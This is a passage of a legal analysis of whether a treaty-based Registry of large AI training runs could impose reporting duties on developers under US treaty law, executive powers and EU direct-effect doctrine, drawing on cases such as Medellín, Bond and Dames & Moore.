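The Senate often decides whether a treaty is self-executing before any court considers it. When it consented to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it declared the main provisions non-self-executing, and American courts have treated them that way. Since *Medellín*, the executive branch and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee have taken care to specify whether each treaty needs new legislation, so a drafter cannot assume they will leave the question open.

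Scholars dispute whether these declarations are valid. Just Security's *Non-Self-Executing Treaties in the Draft Restatement of Foreign Relations Law* distinguishes five possible readings of them and describes two as probably unconstitutional. In *Four Problems with the Draft Restatement's Treatment of Treaty Self-Execution*, Vázquez (2016) accepts that they are valid and effective, although he is otherwise critical of the doctrine. It is safer for drafters to assume that he is right.

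A declaration that a treaty is not self-executing does not change the United States' obligation to other countries, and Just Security notes that the United States has made this clear every time. This causes no problem for an ordinary clause that obliges Parties to require reporting, because the United States still owes the other Parties a reporting law and Congress still has to pass one.

A Senate declaration that the treaty is not self-executing would conflict with the model article for the Registry, whose second paragraph binds developers directly "whether or not the Party has adopted implementing law". The United States would be promising France and China a direct obligation that its Senate had told American courts not to enforce. The other Parties could reasonably treat the declaration as a reservation, a statement by which a state excludes or changes a treaty term for itself, and could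 ask whether the treaty permits it. The drafters could prohibit reservations to that paragraph, but the Senate might then reject the whole treaty.

### Crimes and public money

According to Vázquez, lawyers widely agree that only a statute can make conduct a federal crime, so a treaty cannot do so by itself, whatever its wording and even with the Senate's approval. Dodge, in *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States*, traces the rule to the early years of the republic. In 1793 the government prosecuted Gideon Henfield, an American who had served on a French privateer, for violating US treaties, although no statute made his conduct a crime. The prosecution failed, and Congress passed the Neutrality Act the following year. In *United States v. Hudson* (1812) and *United States v. Coolidge* (1816), the Supreme Court rejected prosecutions for crimes that Congress had not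 defined, and lawyers have generally assumed that these decisions also rule out crimes defined only by treaty. Because the House of Representatives does not vote on treaties, the rule also ensures that both chambers approve new federal crimes.

The rule is less secure than its age suggests. Marty Lederman, a law professor who commented on Dodge's post, objects that no Supreme Court decision establishes it, including *Hudson* and *Coolidge*. Still, a prosecutor would be unwise to test the rule against an AI developer that can afford excellent lawyers.

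The rule on money is firmer. Article I of the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law", and it requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House. A treaty can commit the United States to paying a share of the Registry's costs, but Congress must appropriate the money. Congress must also fund the salaries of any federal officials who check developers' reports.

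According to Vázquez, a provision that exceeds these limits has no force in domestic law, so neither federal officials nor judges can enforce it. The rest of the treaty may still take effect. If a treaty required developers to report and made failure to report a crime, an American court would disregard the criminal provision but could still consider the reporting duty. It is less clear whether a treaty can impose civil fines directly. The rule on crimes does not clearly cover them, but the familiar self-executing treaties provide for damages between private parties, not for fines payable to a government.

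### What happened to the chemical weapons law in *Bond*

A treaty cannot create criminal penalties by itself, so an effective reporting duty will probably need an act of Congress. *Bond v. United States* (2014) shows how the Supreme Court may treat such an act.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, discovered that her friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant after an affair with Bond's husband. Bettauer (2014) recounts in *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority* that Bond tried 24 times to poison Haynes with two toxic chemicals. Bond spread the powder on the door handles of Haynes's house and car, but Haynes usually noticed it and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. The local police in Pennsylvania did nothing. Haynes then went to federal postal inspectors, who filmed Bond stealing Haynes's mail and putting one of the chemicals on the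 muffler of Haynes's car.

Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute follows the treaty's broad definition, which covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals. Possessing or using one is a crime except for listed purposes, such as farming and research. Bond pleaded guilty while reserving her right to appeal, and the court sentenced her to six years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*. She argued that the Constitution left crimes like hers to the states. An appeals court first held that she could not raise that argument, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 2011 and sent the case back. The appeals court then upheld her conviction.

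When the case returned to the Supreme Court, Justice Elena Kagan asked whether the convention could have been self-executing. Dodge answers that it could not, at least in the sense of creating a crime, and that its drafters did not try to make it so. Article VII requires each party to "adopt the necessary measures" under its own constitutional processes, including penal legislation. In the Court's opinion, Roberts likewise described the convention as non-self-executing and said that it creates obligations only for the states that have joined it. Bond could therefore have violated the statute but not the convention.

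All nine Justices voted to overturn the conviction. Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the statute did not cover what Bond had done. He reasoned that the states normally punish ordinary crime, so the Court would require a "clear indication" from Congress before reading a federal statute to reach a purely local assault. The broad definition was not clear enough. Taken literally, it might make poisoning a goldfish with vinegar a federal crime, and nobody would ordinarily call Bond's powders a chemical weapon. The majority did not decide whether the convention itself covered Bond's acts. If it did, Pennsylvania's criminal law could meet the American obligation.

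In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought the chemical weapons statute plainly covered Bond's conduct. Scalia asked whether a clear law now needed an extra clause saying "and we really mean it". All three would have decided the constitutional question, which would have required revisiting *Missouri v. Holland* (1920).

That case arose after lower courts struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds because they thought it exceeded Congress's powers. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. Missouri challenged the new law and lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if a treaty is valid, there can be "no dispute about the validity of the statute" that implements it. On this view, a treaty can give Congress power over matters it could not otherwise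 regulate. Scalia replied in *Bond* that the power to make treaties does not include the power to implement them, and Thomas would have limited treaties to dealings with other nations, excluding purely domestic affairs. The majority left *Holland* in place without deciding whether Holmes was right.

A reporting law for AI developers probably does not need to rely on *Holland*, because Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and a commercial training run above 10^26 FLOP depends on chips, capital and customers from far beyond one state. The government had given up the commerce argument in *Bond*, as Dodge (2014) points out in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, so it relied on the treaty power. Thomas's narrower view of treaties also seems possible to satisfy here, since a system in which the United States, France and China tell each other about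 powerful AI is clearly a matter between nations.

The requirement of clear wording is more likely to matter. Marquette Law School's *US Supreme Court Review* (2014) warns that implementing laws will now need "ultra-clear evidence" that Congress meant to enter the states' traditional domain, which may be hard to obtain because the subject is politically sensitive. But Dodge sees the Court applying to treaties the same rule it applied to a federal firearms law in 1971, and Congress can still meet it. His reading fits the opinion better, and training runs are hardly a traditional subject of state criminal law. Still, a statute with the 10^22 FLOP threshold that Scher and colleagues propose would reach university laboratories. If it carried prison terms, a professor charged with failing to report might argue, as Bond did, that Congress did not mean to cover people like her. Naming universities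 in the statute would defeat that argument.

### Treaties that govern companies without a statute

American courts apply some treaties directly to companies. In *Trans World Airlines v. Franklin Mint* (1984), the Supreme Court described the Warsaw Convention on air travel as self-executing and said it needed no domestic legislation to have the force of law. The Montreal Convention of 1999, which has largely replaced it, is also self-executing, so an injured passenger can rely on the treaty itself when suing an airline.

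A 1980 UN convention on the international sale of goods governs most sales between companies in different member states unless the companies opt out. In *Delchi Carrier v. Rotorex* (1995), a federal appeals court applied it to an American manufacturer whose compressors did not match the sample it had sent to an Italian buyer. The manufacturer had to pay damages under the convention's rules.

Courts can apply these conventions more easily because everything else a lawsuit needs already exists. An injured passenger has a reason to sue, and courts routinely hear injury claims and calculate damages. The treaty changes only the rule that decides who pays, and Congress does not have to fund anything. In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), the Supreme Court explained that a treaty can contain individual rights that courts enforce between private parties, much like ordinary domestic law.

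If the California developer fails to file a report it owes to a regulator, no particular person suffers a loss that a court could measure in dollars. An agency therefore has to enforce the duty, and it also has to judge whether the failure was an oversight or concealment.

The Montreal Convention contains both kinds of duty. Its liability article sets out what the carrier owes the passenger, while Article 50 provides that "States Parties shall require their carriers to maintain adequate insurance". The drafters placed a duty directly on the carrier when passengers would enforce it, and told states to impose the duty when governments would have to enforce it.

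No rule confines self-executing treaties to private law. *Medellín* and section 310 both leave room for a precise regulatory duty that applies to companies immediately. But a developer's lawyer would point out that the best-known precedents all involve someone claiming property, money or some other personal right.

### Who could sue the developer

Even the Warsaw Convention did not always pass the last step of the test. In 1957 the federal appeals court in New York held that the convention did not itself give anyone a right to sue, so claimants had to find one in some other law. The same court reversed that position in *Benjamins v. British European Airways* (1978).

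Courts begin with a presumption against private claims. In a footnote to *Medellín*, the Supreme Court quoted the previous Restatement's view that international agreements, even those that directly benefit private persons, generally create neither private rights nor a right to sue in domestic courts. The current Restatement covers the right to sue separately from self-execution, in section 311. Vázquez prefers to call it a form of self-execution, because judges often use the term that way. A drafter has to provide for the right to sue under either classification.

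The Registry is an obvious claimant, but it would need recognition as a legal person in American law and an express right to bring claims, as the oil fund has in its member states. A rival developer that had reported its own runs would have to show that the missing report harmed it. The federal government is more likely to be allowed to sue. In *Sanitary District of Chicago v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let the Attorney General sue without statutory authorisation, partly to carry out treaty obligations concerning the Great Lakes. But the main ground was interstate and foreign commerce, and the defendant was a public body. Schaefer finds conflicting signals even on whether the government has an inherent right to challenge state laws that violate international agreements.

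A self-executing duty can affect litigation without giving anyone a new claim. Vázquez notes that a defendant may rely on such a treaty, and that existing statutes may supply a right to sue, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge the actions of federal agencies. For example, if a business partner sued the California developer for disclosing confidential plans to the Registry, the developer could answer that the treaty, as federal law, required the disclosure.

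### The dispute over silent treaties

Treaties seldom specify their effect in national courts, because the governments negotiating them have very different constitutions and each prefers to determine that effect for itself. Justice Stephen Breyer emphasized this in his *Medellín* dissent, criticizing the majority for looking for an explicit statement in treaty language.

If the text does not specify whether the clause is self-executing, the outcome depends on what a court presumes. Vázquez argues for a presumption that treaties are self-executing. He relies on the Supremacy Clause, *Percheman*, and the many cases in which the Supreme Court enforced a treaty without discussing whether it was self-executing. He also thinks courts should look for the shared intention of all the parties to the treaty. The views of the U.S. President and Senate are evidence of that intention, but they are decisive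 only when expressed in a declaration. He believes the Court in *Medellín* read "undertakes to comply" as a duty to use best efforts, which is too open-ended for judges to enforce. If he is right, *Medellín* is weak authority against enforcing a duty that specifies a number and a deadline.

Other critics object to the search for intent itself. Sloss (2012) calls the intent of the treaty makers "fictitious". He would have courts interpret the treaty to determine what the United States has promised, then look to American constitutional and statutory law to determine which part of the government must fulfill that promise. Ramsey (2015) argues that because the Constitution makes treaties binding on judges, the President and Senate cannot prevent judicial enforcement merely by preferring it. He accepts that courts cannot enforce a treaty whose text calls for legislation. In *Self-Executing Treaties*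 (published online 2017), Jordan Paust rejects the whole distinction between self-executing and non-self-executing treaties as "a judicially invented notion".

The defenders of *Medellín* are more worried about who makes American law. Roberts wrote that senators could never be sure what they were voting on if judges decided afterwards, treaty by treaty, which ones counted as federal law. John Yoo argued for a presumption against self-execution in two 1999 law review articles. He reasoned that without one, the President and the Senate could regulate domestically, without the House, on subjects that the Constitution gives to Congress as a whole. Bradley (2009), in *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality*, points out that lawyers have accepted the need for self-execution at least since *Foster*. He argues that the Supremacy Clause does not settle how far courts should enforce treaties, and that the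 understanding of the American treaty makers is what matters.

The critics' reading seems to fit the constitutional text better, since the text makes no exception for treaties that need legislation. Yoo's concern about the House is still serious for AI, where a treaty could impose rules on a whole industry without the House ever having debated them. The defenders are also the better guide to how the Senate behaves. On a company clause, the two camps are closer than they sound, because under *Medellín*, plain language can make a clause self-executing. They would disagree about a clause whose language was not plain.

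### The three clauses in an American court

Suppose the United States ratifies the Registry treaty, Congress passes no implementing law, and the California developer starts a training run above 10^26 FLOP without reporting it.

| Wording | Probable holding | Position of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| State clause | Possibly self-executing, but only as a duty on the federal government | No duty |
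| Require clause | Non-self-executing | No duty |
| Company clause, with a Senate declaration against self-execution | Non-self-executing | No duty that American courts will apply |
| Company clause, with no declaration and the executive's support | Probably self-executing | A duty in federal law, with no criminal penalty and perhaps nobody entitled to sue |

The state clause is better drafted than Article 94 of the UN Charter because it uses "shall" and leaves no choice about what to report or when. Sending a document abroad also requires no new law, so a judge could call the clause self-executing. But it would still bind only the government. At most, someone might use the Administrative Procedure Act to demand that an agency pass on information it already had, but courts would be reluctant to supervise something close to diplomacy.

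"Each Party shall require developers to report" fails at the first step because it promises future government action, like the English text in *Foster* and Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A court would almost certainly hold it non-self-executing, and the critics of *Medellín* would mostly agree. Vázquez's presumption would not change this result, because he accepts that a treaty needs legislation when legislation is expected to carry out its aims.

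Only the company clause is a close case. It names developers, sets a threshold and a date, and requires no further action by Congress. Lederman's comment on the bird treaty supports reading the clause as self-executing. That treaty provided that closed hunting seasons "shall be established", which left Congress to establish them. Lederman writes that if the treaty had created the seasons itself, it would have placed a legal obligation on Missouri's hunters, though without any sanction. The company clause does impose its obligation directly.

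The developer would reply that treaties ordinarily bind governments, that the Registry has diplomatic means of pursuing a missing report, and that other Parties' courts do not apply the clause. It would win easily if the Senate had attached a declaration that the treaty was not self-executing, as the Senate would most likely do for a treaty that regulates a powerful American industry. If the Senate had said nothing, the executive's view could decide the case, because courts give it great weight. A court would probably hold that the duty was federal law if the Justice Department supported the Registry, but the developer would be more likely to win if the department opposed the Registry. The second paragraph of the model article would improve the Registry's chances whichever side the department took, because it is the plain language that Roberts asked for.

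A ruling that the clause is self-executing might still achieve little. If the government sued and the court accepted its right to do so, the judge could declare that the developer had broken the law and order it to file the report, but the training run might be over by then. Congress could also end the duty at any time, because American courts follow a later federal statute over an earlier treaty, even when that puts the United States in breach.

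## What a US President can impose on developers without a new statute

A President who expects the Senate to reject the Registry treaty, or to make it unenforceable in American courts, can make an international commitment without the Senate's consent. The United States makes most of its international commitments this way, according to Mulligan, and many of them are executive agreements that bind the country internationally. Whether an executive agreement could require the California developer to report a training run depends on the legal authority behind the agreement.

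| Basis of the commitment | Vote in Congress | Duty for a company? |
|---|---|---|
| A new law approving the agreement | Simple majority in both chambers | Yes, if the law imposes one |
| A statute already in force | None | Only a duty that the statute lets the government impose |
| A treaty already in force | None beyond the Senate's earlier consent | Only if the older treaty or a statute supports it |
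| The President's own constitutional powers | None | Probably no duty to act, though a company may lose a legal claim |
| A non-binding understanding | None | No |

Congress approved the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada by passing a law in 2020. Under that law, the agreement cannot override American statutes and private parties cannot sue on it, so a company's duties come from statutes rather than from the agreement itself. Approving an agreement this way does not help a President who wants to avoid new legislation.

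The State Department most often relies on existing statutes as authority for international agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), which examined the department's published reports up to October 2025. Some of those statutes expressly let the President make agreements, while others do not mention them. The department relied least on older treaties. The Supreme Court once upheld an agreement with Japan about criminal jurisdiction over American troops, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements. But the senators also knew this agreement was coming, and it is unclear whether the Court would have ruled the same way otherwise. If the Registry treaty is to allow later agreements on technical details, its drafters should therefore say so in the text before the Senate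 votes.

The department cited only the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution for several agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine and an agreement with Italy on protecting classified information. Article II makes the President commander-in-chief but does not mention executive agreements, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have not explained in much detail how far the President's power to make them goes.

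### The President's memorandum in *Medellín*

In February 2005, President Bush stated in a memorandum to the Attorney General that state courts would give effect to the International Court of Justice's judgment on the 51 Mexican prisoners. His administration agreed with Texas that the judgment was not enforceable in American courts by itself, but argued that the memorandum made it enforceable.

In *Medellín*, Chief Justice Roberts tested that argument with a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Under this framework, a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. When Congress has neither authorised nor opposed the action, the President's power is uncertain.

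The administration said that the Senate, by consenting to the UN Charter and a related protocol, had implicitly authorised the President to carry out the Court's judgments. Roberts concluded the opposite, reasoning that the Senate had consented to treaties that were not self-executing, so a President who gave them domestic force on his own was going against the Senate's decision. Roberts wrote that a President can use diplomacy to meet the country's obligations, but cannot make a non-self-executing treaty self-executing on his own. The President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not give him this power either, because the treaty obligation was not yet domestic law.

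A presidential order to the California developer would fail for the same reason if it relied only on a non-self-executing Registry treaty. The Senate's declaration limits the President as well as the courts.

### Iranian debts and Canadian potatoes

The Bush administration also relied on the President's power to settle disputes with other countries. The best authority for that power is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, claimed that Iran's atomic energy organisation owed it about $3.4 million for studying sites for a nuclear power plant. It sued in December 1979, a few weeks after militants took American hostages in Tehran and President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets. A court let the firm attach property of Iranian banks as security for its claim.

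The hostages came home in January 1981 under an agreement that neither the Senate nor Congress had approved. The United States promised to end lawsuits like this one and send the claims to a new international tribunal. President Ronald Reagan then suspended the claims in American courts, and the firm challenged the government's actions.

The Supreme Court ruled for the government. A 1977 statute on economic emergencies expressly covered the frozen assets and let the President cancel the attachments. No statute expressly let him suspend lawsuits, but the Court found that Congress had long accepted the practice. Presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign governments since 1799, including at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had created a procedure for distributing the money from such settlements.

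*Dames & Moore* is the strongest precedent for presidential power over private companies, since the firm lost a pending lawsuit through an agreement that Congress never voted on. But the judges stressed that their decision was narrow and did not recognise a general power to settle claims. In *Medellín*, Roberts confined this line of cases to settlements of such civil claims, which presidents have a long history of making. No comparable history supports an order to report training runs. Reagan's order also gave Dames & Moore another forum for its claim, while a reporting duty would require a developer to do something it had never agreed to do.

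A lesser-known dispute about potatoes is closer to the Registry's problem. In 1948 the United States and Canada agreed that Canadian seed potatoes would go to American farmers for planting and not to shops, where they would undercut a crop whose price the US government was supporting. Guy W. Capps, Inc., a Virginia importer, promised its Canadian supplier to respect this and then sold a shipload to a grocery chain. The US government sued for damages. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), a federal appeals court held the agreement unenforceable, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and Congress had set a different procedure for limiting farm imports. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 1955 without ruling on the President's powers, so the case is persuasive rather than conclusive, though a developer's lawyer would still cite it early.

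An executive agreement may remove a duty more easily than it creates one. California once required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court blocked that law by five votes to four because it conflicted with the President's policy, expressed in agreements with Germany, Austria and France, of settling those claims through a voluntary international commission. An executive agreement on AI reporting could conceivably endanger a state's AI disclosure law in the same way. The risk is modest, because in *Medellín* the Court treated *Garamendi*, too, as a case about settling claims. A sentence in the agreement preserving stricter national and state rules would reduce it further.

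### Mercury and the statutes already on the books

A President can join a binding agreement about industry without a new statute, as happened with the Minamata Convention on Mercury. The convention restricts mercury trade, the use of mercury in products, and mercury emissions from sources such as coal-fired power plants. The United States signed and formally accepted it on 6 November 2013, becoming the first country to join.

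President Barack Obama did not send the convention to the Senate. The State Department said that the United States could meet its obligations under existing legislation and regulations. For example, the Clean Air Act already let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit mercury from power plants, and a 2008 statute banned most exports of the metal.

A power company in Ohio therefore had no new domestic duty when the United States joined the convention. It still had to obey the Clean Air Act rules, and the EPA would fine it under that Act for breaking them. The convention restricted the government, which would now breach a promise to other countries if it weakened those rules too far.

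In 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to require companies that produce mercury, or use it in manufacturing, to report periodically to the EPA. Under a 2018 rule, the agency collects figures that the United States can also use in its own reports under the convention.

The Minamata route works when Congress has already legislated on most of the subject, as it had for mercury through decades of environmental law. Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI training, although several bills are pending, so a President would have to rely on a law written for another purpose.

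### The 10^26 reporting rule of 2023

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry towards the needs of national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful AI models. Until the department set its own definition, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the worked example. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

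Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the models against theft, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel this reporting. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on activities planned for the next six months, but it had not adopted the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

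No court had ruled on whether the Act could support the order. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where he needs it to administer the Act, including for studies of whether industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department has long used it for compulsory surveys of industries such as semiconductors. On that view, asking AI developers about models with military uses was ordinary. Critics could answer that Congress wanted to know whether factories could supply the armed forces, and that an open-ended duty to submit safety-test results looks more like the beginning of a regulatory system. Their argument has become easier to make since 2022, because the Supreme Court now requires clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies'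 readings of unclear statutes. The government would still have had a respectable case, because section 705 is broadly worded and a demand for information is a much milder step than a ban on training.

Revoking the order did not change the statute, so another President could use section 705 again if it is in force. In 2018 Congress renewed most of the Act, including this section, only until 30 September 2025. Any use after that date depends on a later extension.

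Section 705 is awkward for the Registry because its fine is small and it restricts disclosure of confidential information. The criminal penalty for a wilful failure to report is at most $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The prison term might worry an executive, but the fine is trivial next to the cost of a training run. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not disclose its information unless the President decides that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. A President would have to make that finding before telling a Registry with Chinese members about the California developer's plans. The President could argue, for instance, that secrecy was fuelling a dangerous race, but few Presidents would want to make that argument.

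Other existing statutes reach parts of the problem:

- The 1977 emergency statute behind *Dames & Moore* lets a President who has declared a national emergency regulate transactions involving foreign interests and demand records about them. It suits a cloud company renting chips to a foreign developer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used it to propose that cloud companies report certain training runs by foreign customers. It fits poorly when an American company trains a model on its own chips at home.
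- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 could cover a developer that wants to send a trained model abroad. A report due 30 days before training begins is hard to connect to an export that may never happen.

A carefully worded executive agreement could rely on these powers. It could include both the state clause and the require clause, since the government would collect reports under section 705 and send the Registry what it may lawfully disclose. The company clause would add nothing in an American court because, without Senate consent or an act of Congress, it would rest on the President's own powers, which *Capps* suggests do not extend to regulating commerce.

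The larger weakness of an executive order is that a later President can revoke it. Trump's revocation in January 2025 breached no international obligation, because the reporting rule was purely domestic. If an executive agreement had required the United States to keep such a rule, he could still have revoked the order overnight. The California developer could then have stopped reporting, while the United States would have remained bound to France and China with no domestic rule to carry out its obligation. If the rule had been in a statute, he would have had to persuade Congress to repeal it.

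### When a treaty body changes the threshold

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP may not stay sensible for long, so the Registry's members would probably want to change it at annual meetings, without another round of ratification. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, considered how such decisions affect American law in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006).

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required developed countries to stop producing methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for critical uses that its parties agreed to. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes for critical uses the following year. At most about 7,700 tonnes could be newly produced or imported, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The EPA issued a rule with matching totals. The environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the rule still allowed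 too much, because earlier decisions of the parties told countries to use up their stocks before making more. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and the group said that this made the parties' decisions binding on the agency.

The court disagreed, holding that agreements reached after ratification are not American law unless Congress acts, and that other countries must enforce them through negotiation. If the decisions were law, it added, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional questions. The court avoided those questions by reading the decisions as political commitments.

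Suppose the Registry's members vote to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, and the California developer then plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If Congress had written the old threshold into the statute, the developer would owe no report under American law. If Congress had instead required reports of runs "above the threshold set by the Registry", the developer would argue that *NRDC v. EPA* forbids judges to treat the Registry's vote as law. The developer would have a good chance of winning, although the court in that case was interpreting only one statute and one protocol. If a treaty expressly made threshold changes binding, judges would face the constitutional question that the court avoided in 2006.

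Congress had already used a safer method in another part of the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to speed up its phase-out schedule for a chemical if the parties modify the Montreal Protocol to require a faster one. The new limit then binds companies through an American regulation, which they can comment on beforehand and challenge afterwards. A statute on training runs could likewise require an agency to propose a new threshold within, say, 60 days of a Registry vote. The old threshold would still apply for a short time, but developers would know exactly when the new one began to bind them.

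A President acting without Congress can impose less on developers. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act sets no numerical threshold for reporting, so the Commerce Department could change its own threshold by regulation, but it would have to justify the change by the needs of the Act. The Registry's vote might explain why the department was reconsidering the threshold, but it would not supply any legal power to change it.

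### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American fact sheet, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The seventh of the eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has almost the same wording.

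The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list calls it AI. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either government would have to tell the other.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

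Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention that agreement. It records Xi saying that the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

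The two governments' published commitments do not oblige developers to do anything. They concern what the governments will do with each other, and they read like non-binding understandings. A lawyer might argue that the commitment to set up the incident channel is binding, whatever the governments call their documents, but that would help the other government at most. The published text does not require developers to report incidents or training runs, and it does not commit either government to pass a law that would.

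The Case-Zablocki Act provides one way to find out how the US government classifies these understandings. Under the Act, which Congress broadened in 2022, the State Department must send Congress every binding agreement and the more important non-binding ones. It must also publish them, with the legal authority for each, within 120 days of their taking effect. Oral international agreements must be put in writing, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the Act has no similarly explicit rule for non-binding oral understandings, so the one on military AI may never be written down. The Act also exempts non-binding texts made under the Defense Department's authority. That exemption could cover the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries still planned to sign in September, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

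The channel itself gives officials no power to demand a report from the California developer. If the two governments later wanted to use the channel to warn each other about large training runs, the American side would first have to get the information from developers, either by asking for it or by trying section 705 again.

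## Testing whether a reporting clause has direct effect in the European Union

The EU's AI Act already requires the developer in Paris to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when it trains a very large model for the European market. The Act does not require it to notify an international registry. If the EU joined the Registry treaty without changing the Act, the developer would have to report to the Registry only if the treaty's reporting clause had direct effect, including against private companies.

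The EU's founding treaties do not specify when an international agreement has direct effect, so the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has developed a test in its judgments since the 1970s. The agreement must bind the EU, its nature and structure must allow direct effect, and the clause itself must be precise and unconditional. Courts must also be willing to apply the clause against a company, which is the condition the CJEU has said least about.

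### Who has to join the treaty

Under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. In *Haegeman* (1974), the CJEU held that such agreements form an integral part of EU law once they enter into force, so no legislature has to pass a law to incorporate them. They rank below the EU's founding treaties but above its legislation, as Gallo and Labus explain in *The direct effect (or lack thereof) of international law* (2025). The Registry treaty would therefore outrank the AI Act, but the CJEU generally lets people use a treaty to challenge EU legislation only if the treaty has direct effect.

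A reporting clause usually cannot have direct effect as EU law if only the member states have joined the treaty. In *Air Transport Association of America* (2011), American airlines challenged an EU law that brought their flights into the EU's emissions trading scheme. They relied partly on the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, which all the member states had joined. The CJEU refused to test the law against the convention because the EU had not taken over all the member states' powers in the field.

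France is a Party in the worked example, but it may not be free to join alone. Only the EU may conclude a treaty that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) applied this rule to the AI convention of the Council of Europe. The Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the EU's member states, is separate from the Council of Europe. Because the convention and the AI Act largely overlap, the ministers concluded that only the EU should become a party.

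A treaty on training runs would overlap with the AI Act too. But the decision also calls for a separate assessment of each future agreement and describes national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, so France could argue that it should be a party in its own right. Drafters would do well to let both the EU and its member states join. If France joined without the EU, a French court would apply Article 55 of the French constitution instead of the EU's test.

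### What kind of treaty it is

In *Kupferberg* (1982), a case about a German tax on Portuguese port wine, the CJEU held that the parties to an agreement may settle what effect it has in their courts, and that judges decide only if the parties have not. It then gave direct effect to a clause in the agreement with Portugal, even though Portuguese courts might not do the same. A Chinese court's refusal to apply the Registry's reporting clause would therefore not by itself rule out direct effect in Europe. It could still count against the clause, because in *Portugal v Council* (1999) the CJEU denied direct effect to the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), partly because the EU's main trading partners did not let their own courts apply them.

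If the parties have not settled whether a treaty has direct effect, judges look at the treaty's nature and broad logic. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations relied on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to challenge an EU directive on penalties for pollution from ships. The EU is a party to the convention, but the CJEU found that the convention does not generally give individuals rights of their own. Ships enjoy its freedoms through the state whose flag they fly, so the organisations could not use it to challenge the directive.

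The airlines' case involved one treaty that passed this step and one that failed. The Open Skies Agreement between the United States and the EU passed because it contains rules "designed to apply directly and immediately to airlines". The Kyoto Protocol on climate change failed because its parties could meet their commitments in the manner and at the speed they agreed, and left non-compliance to a conference of governments. (Success on Open Skies did not help the airlines much, since the CJEU went on to uphold the EU law.)

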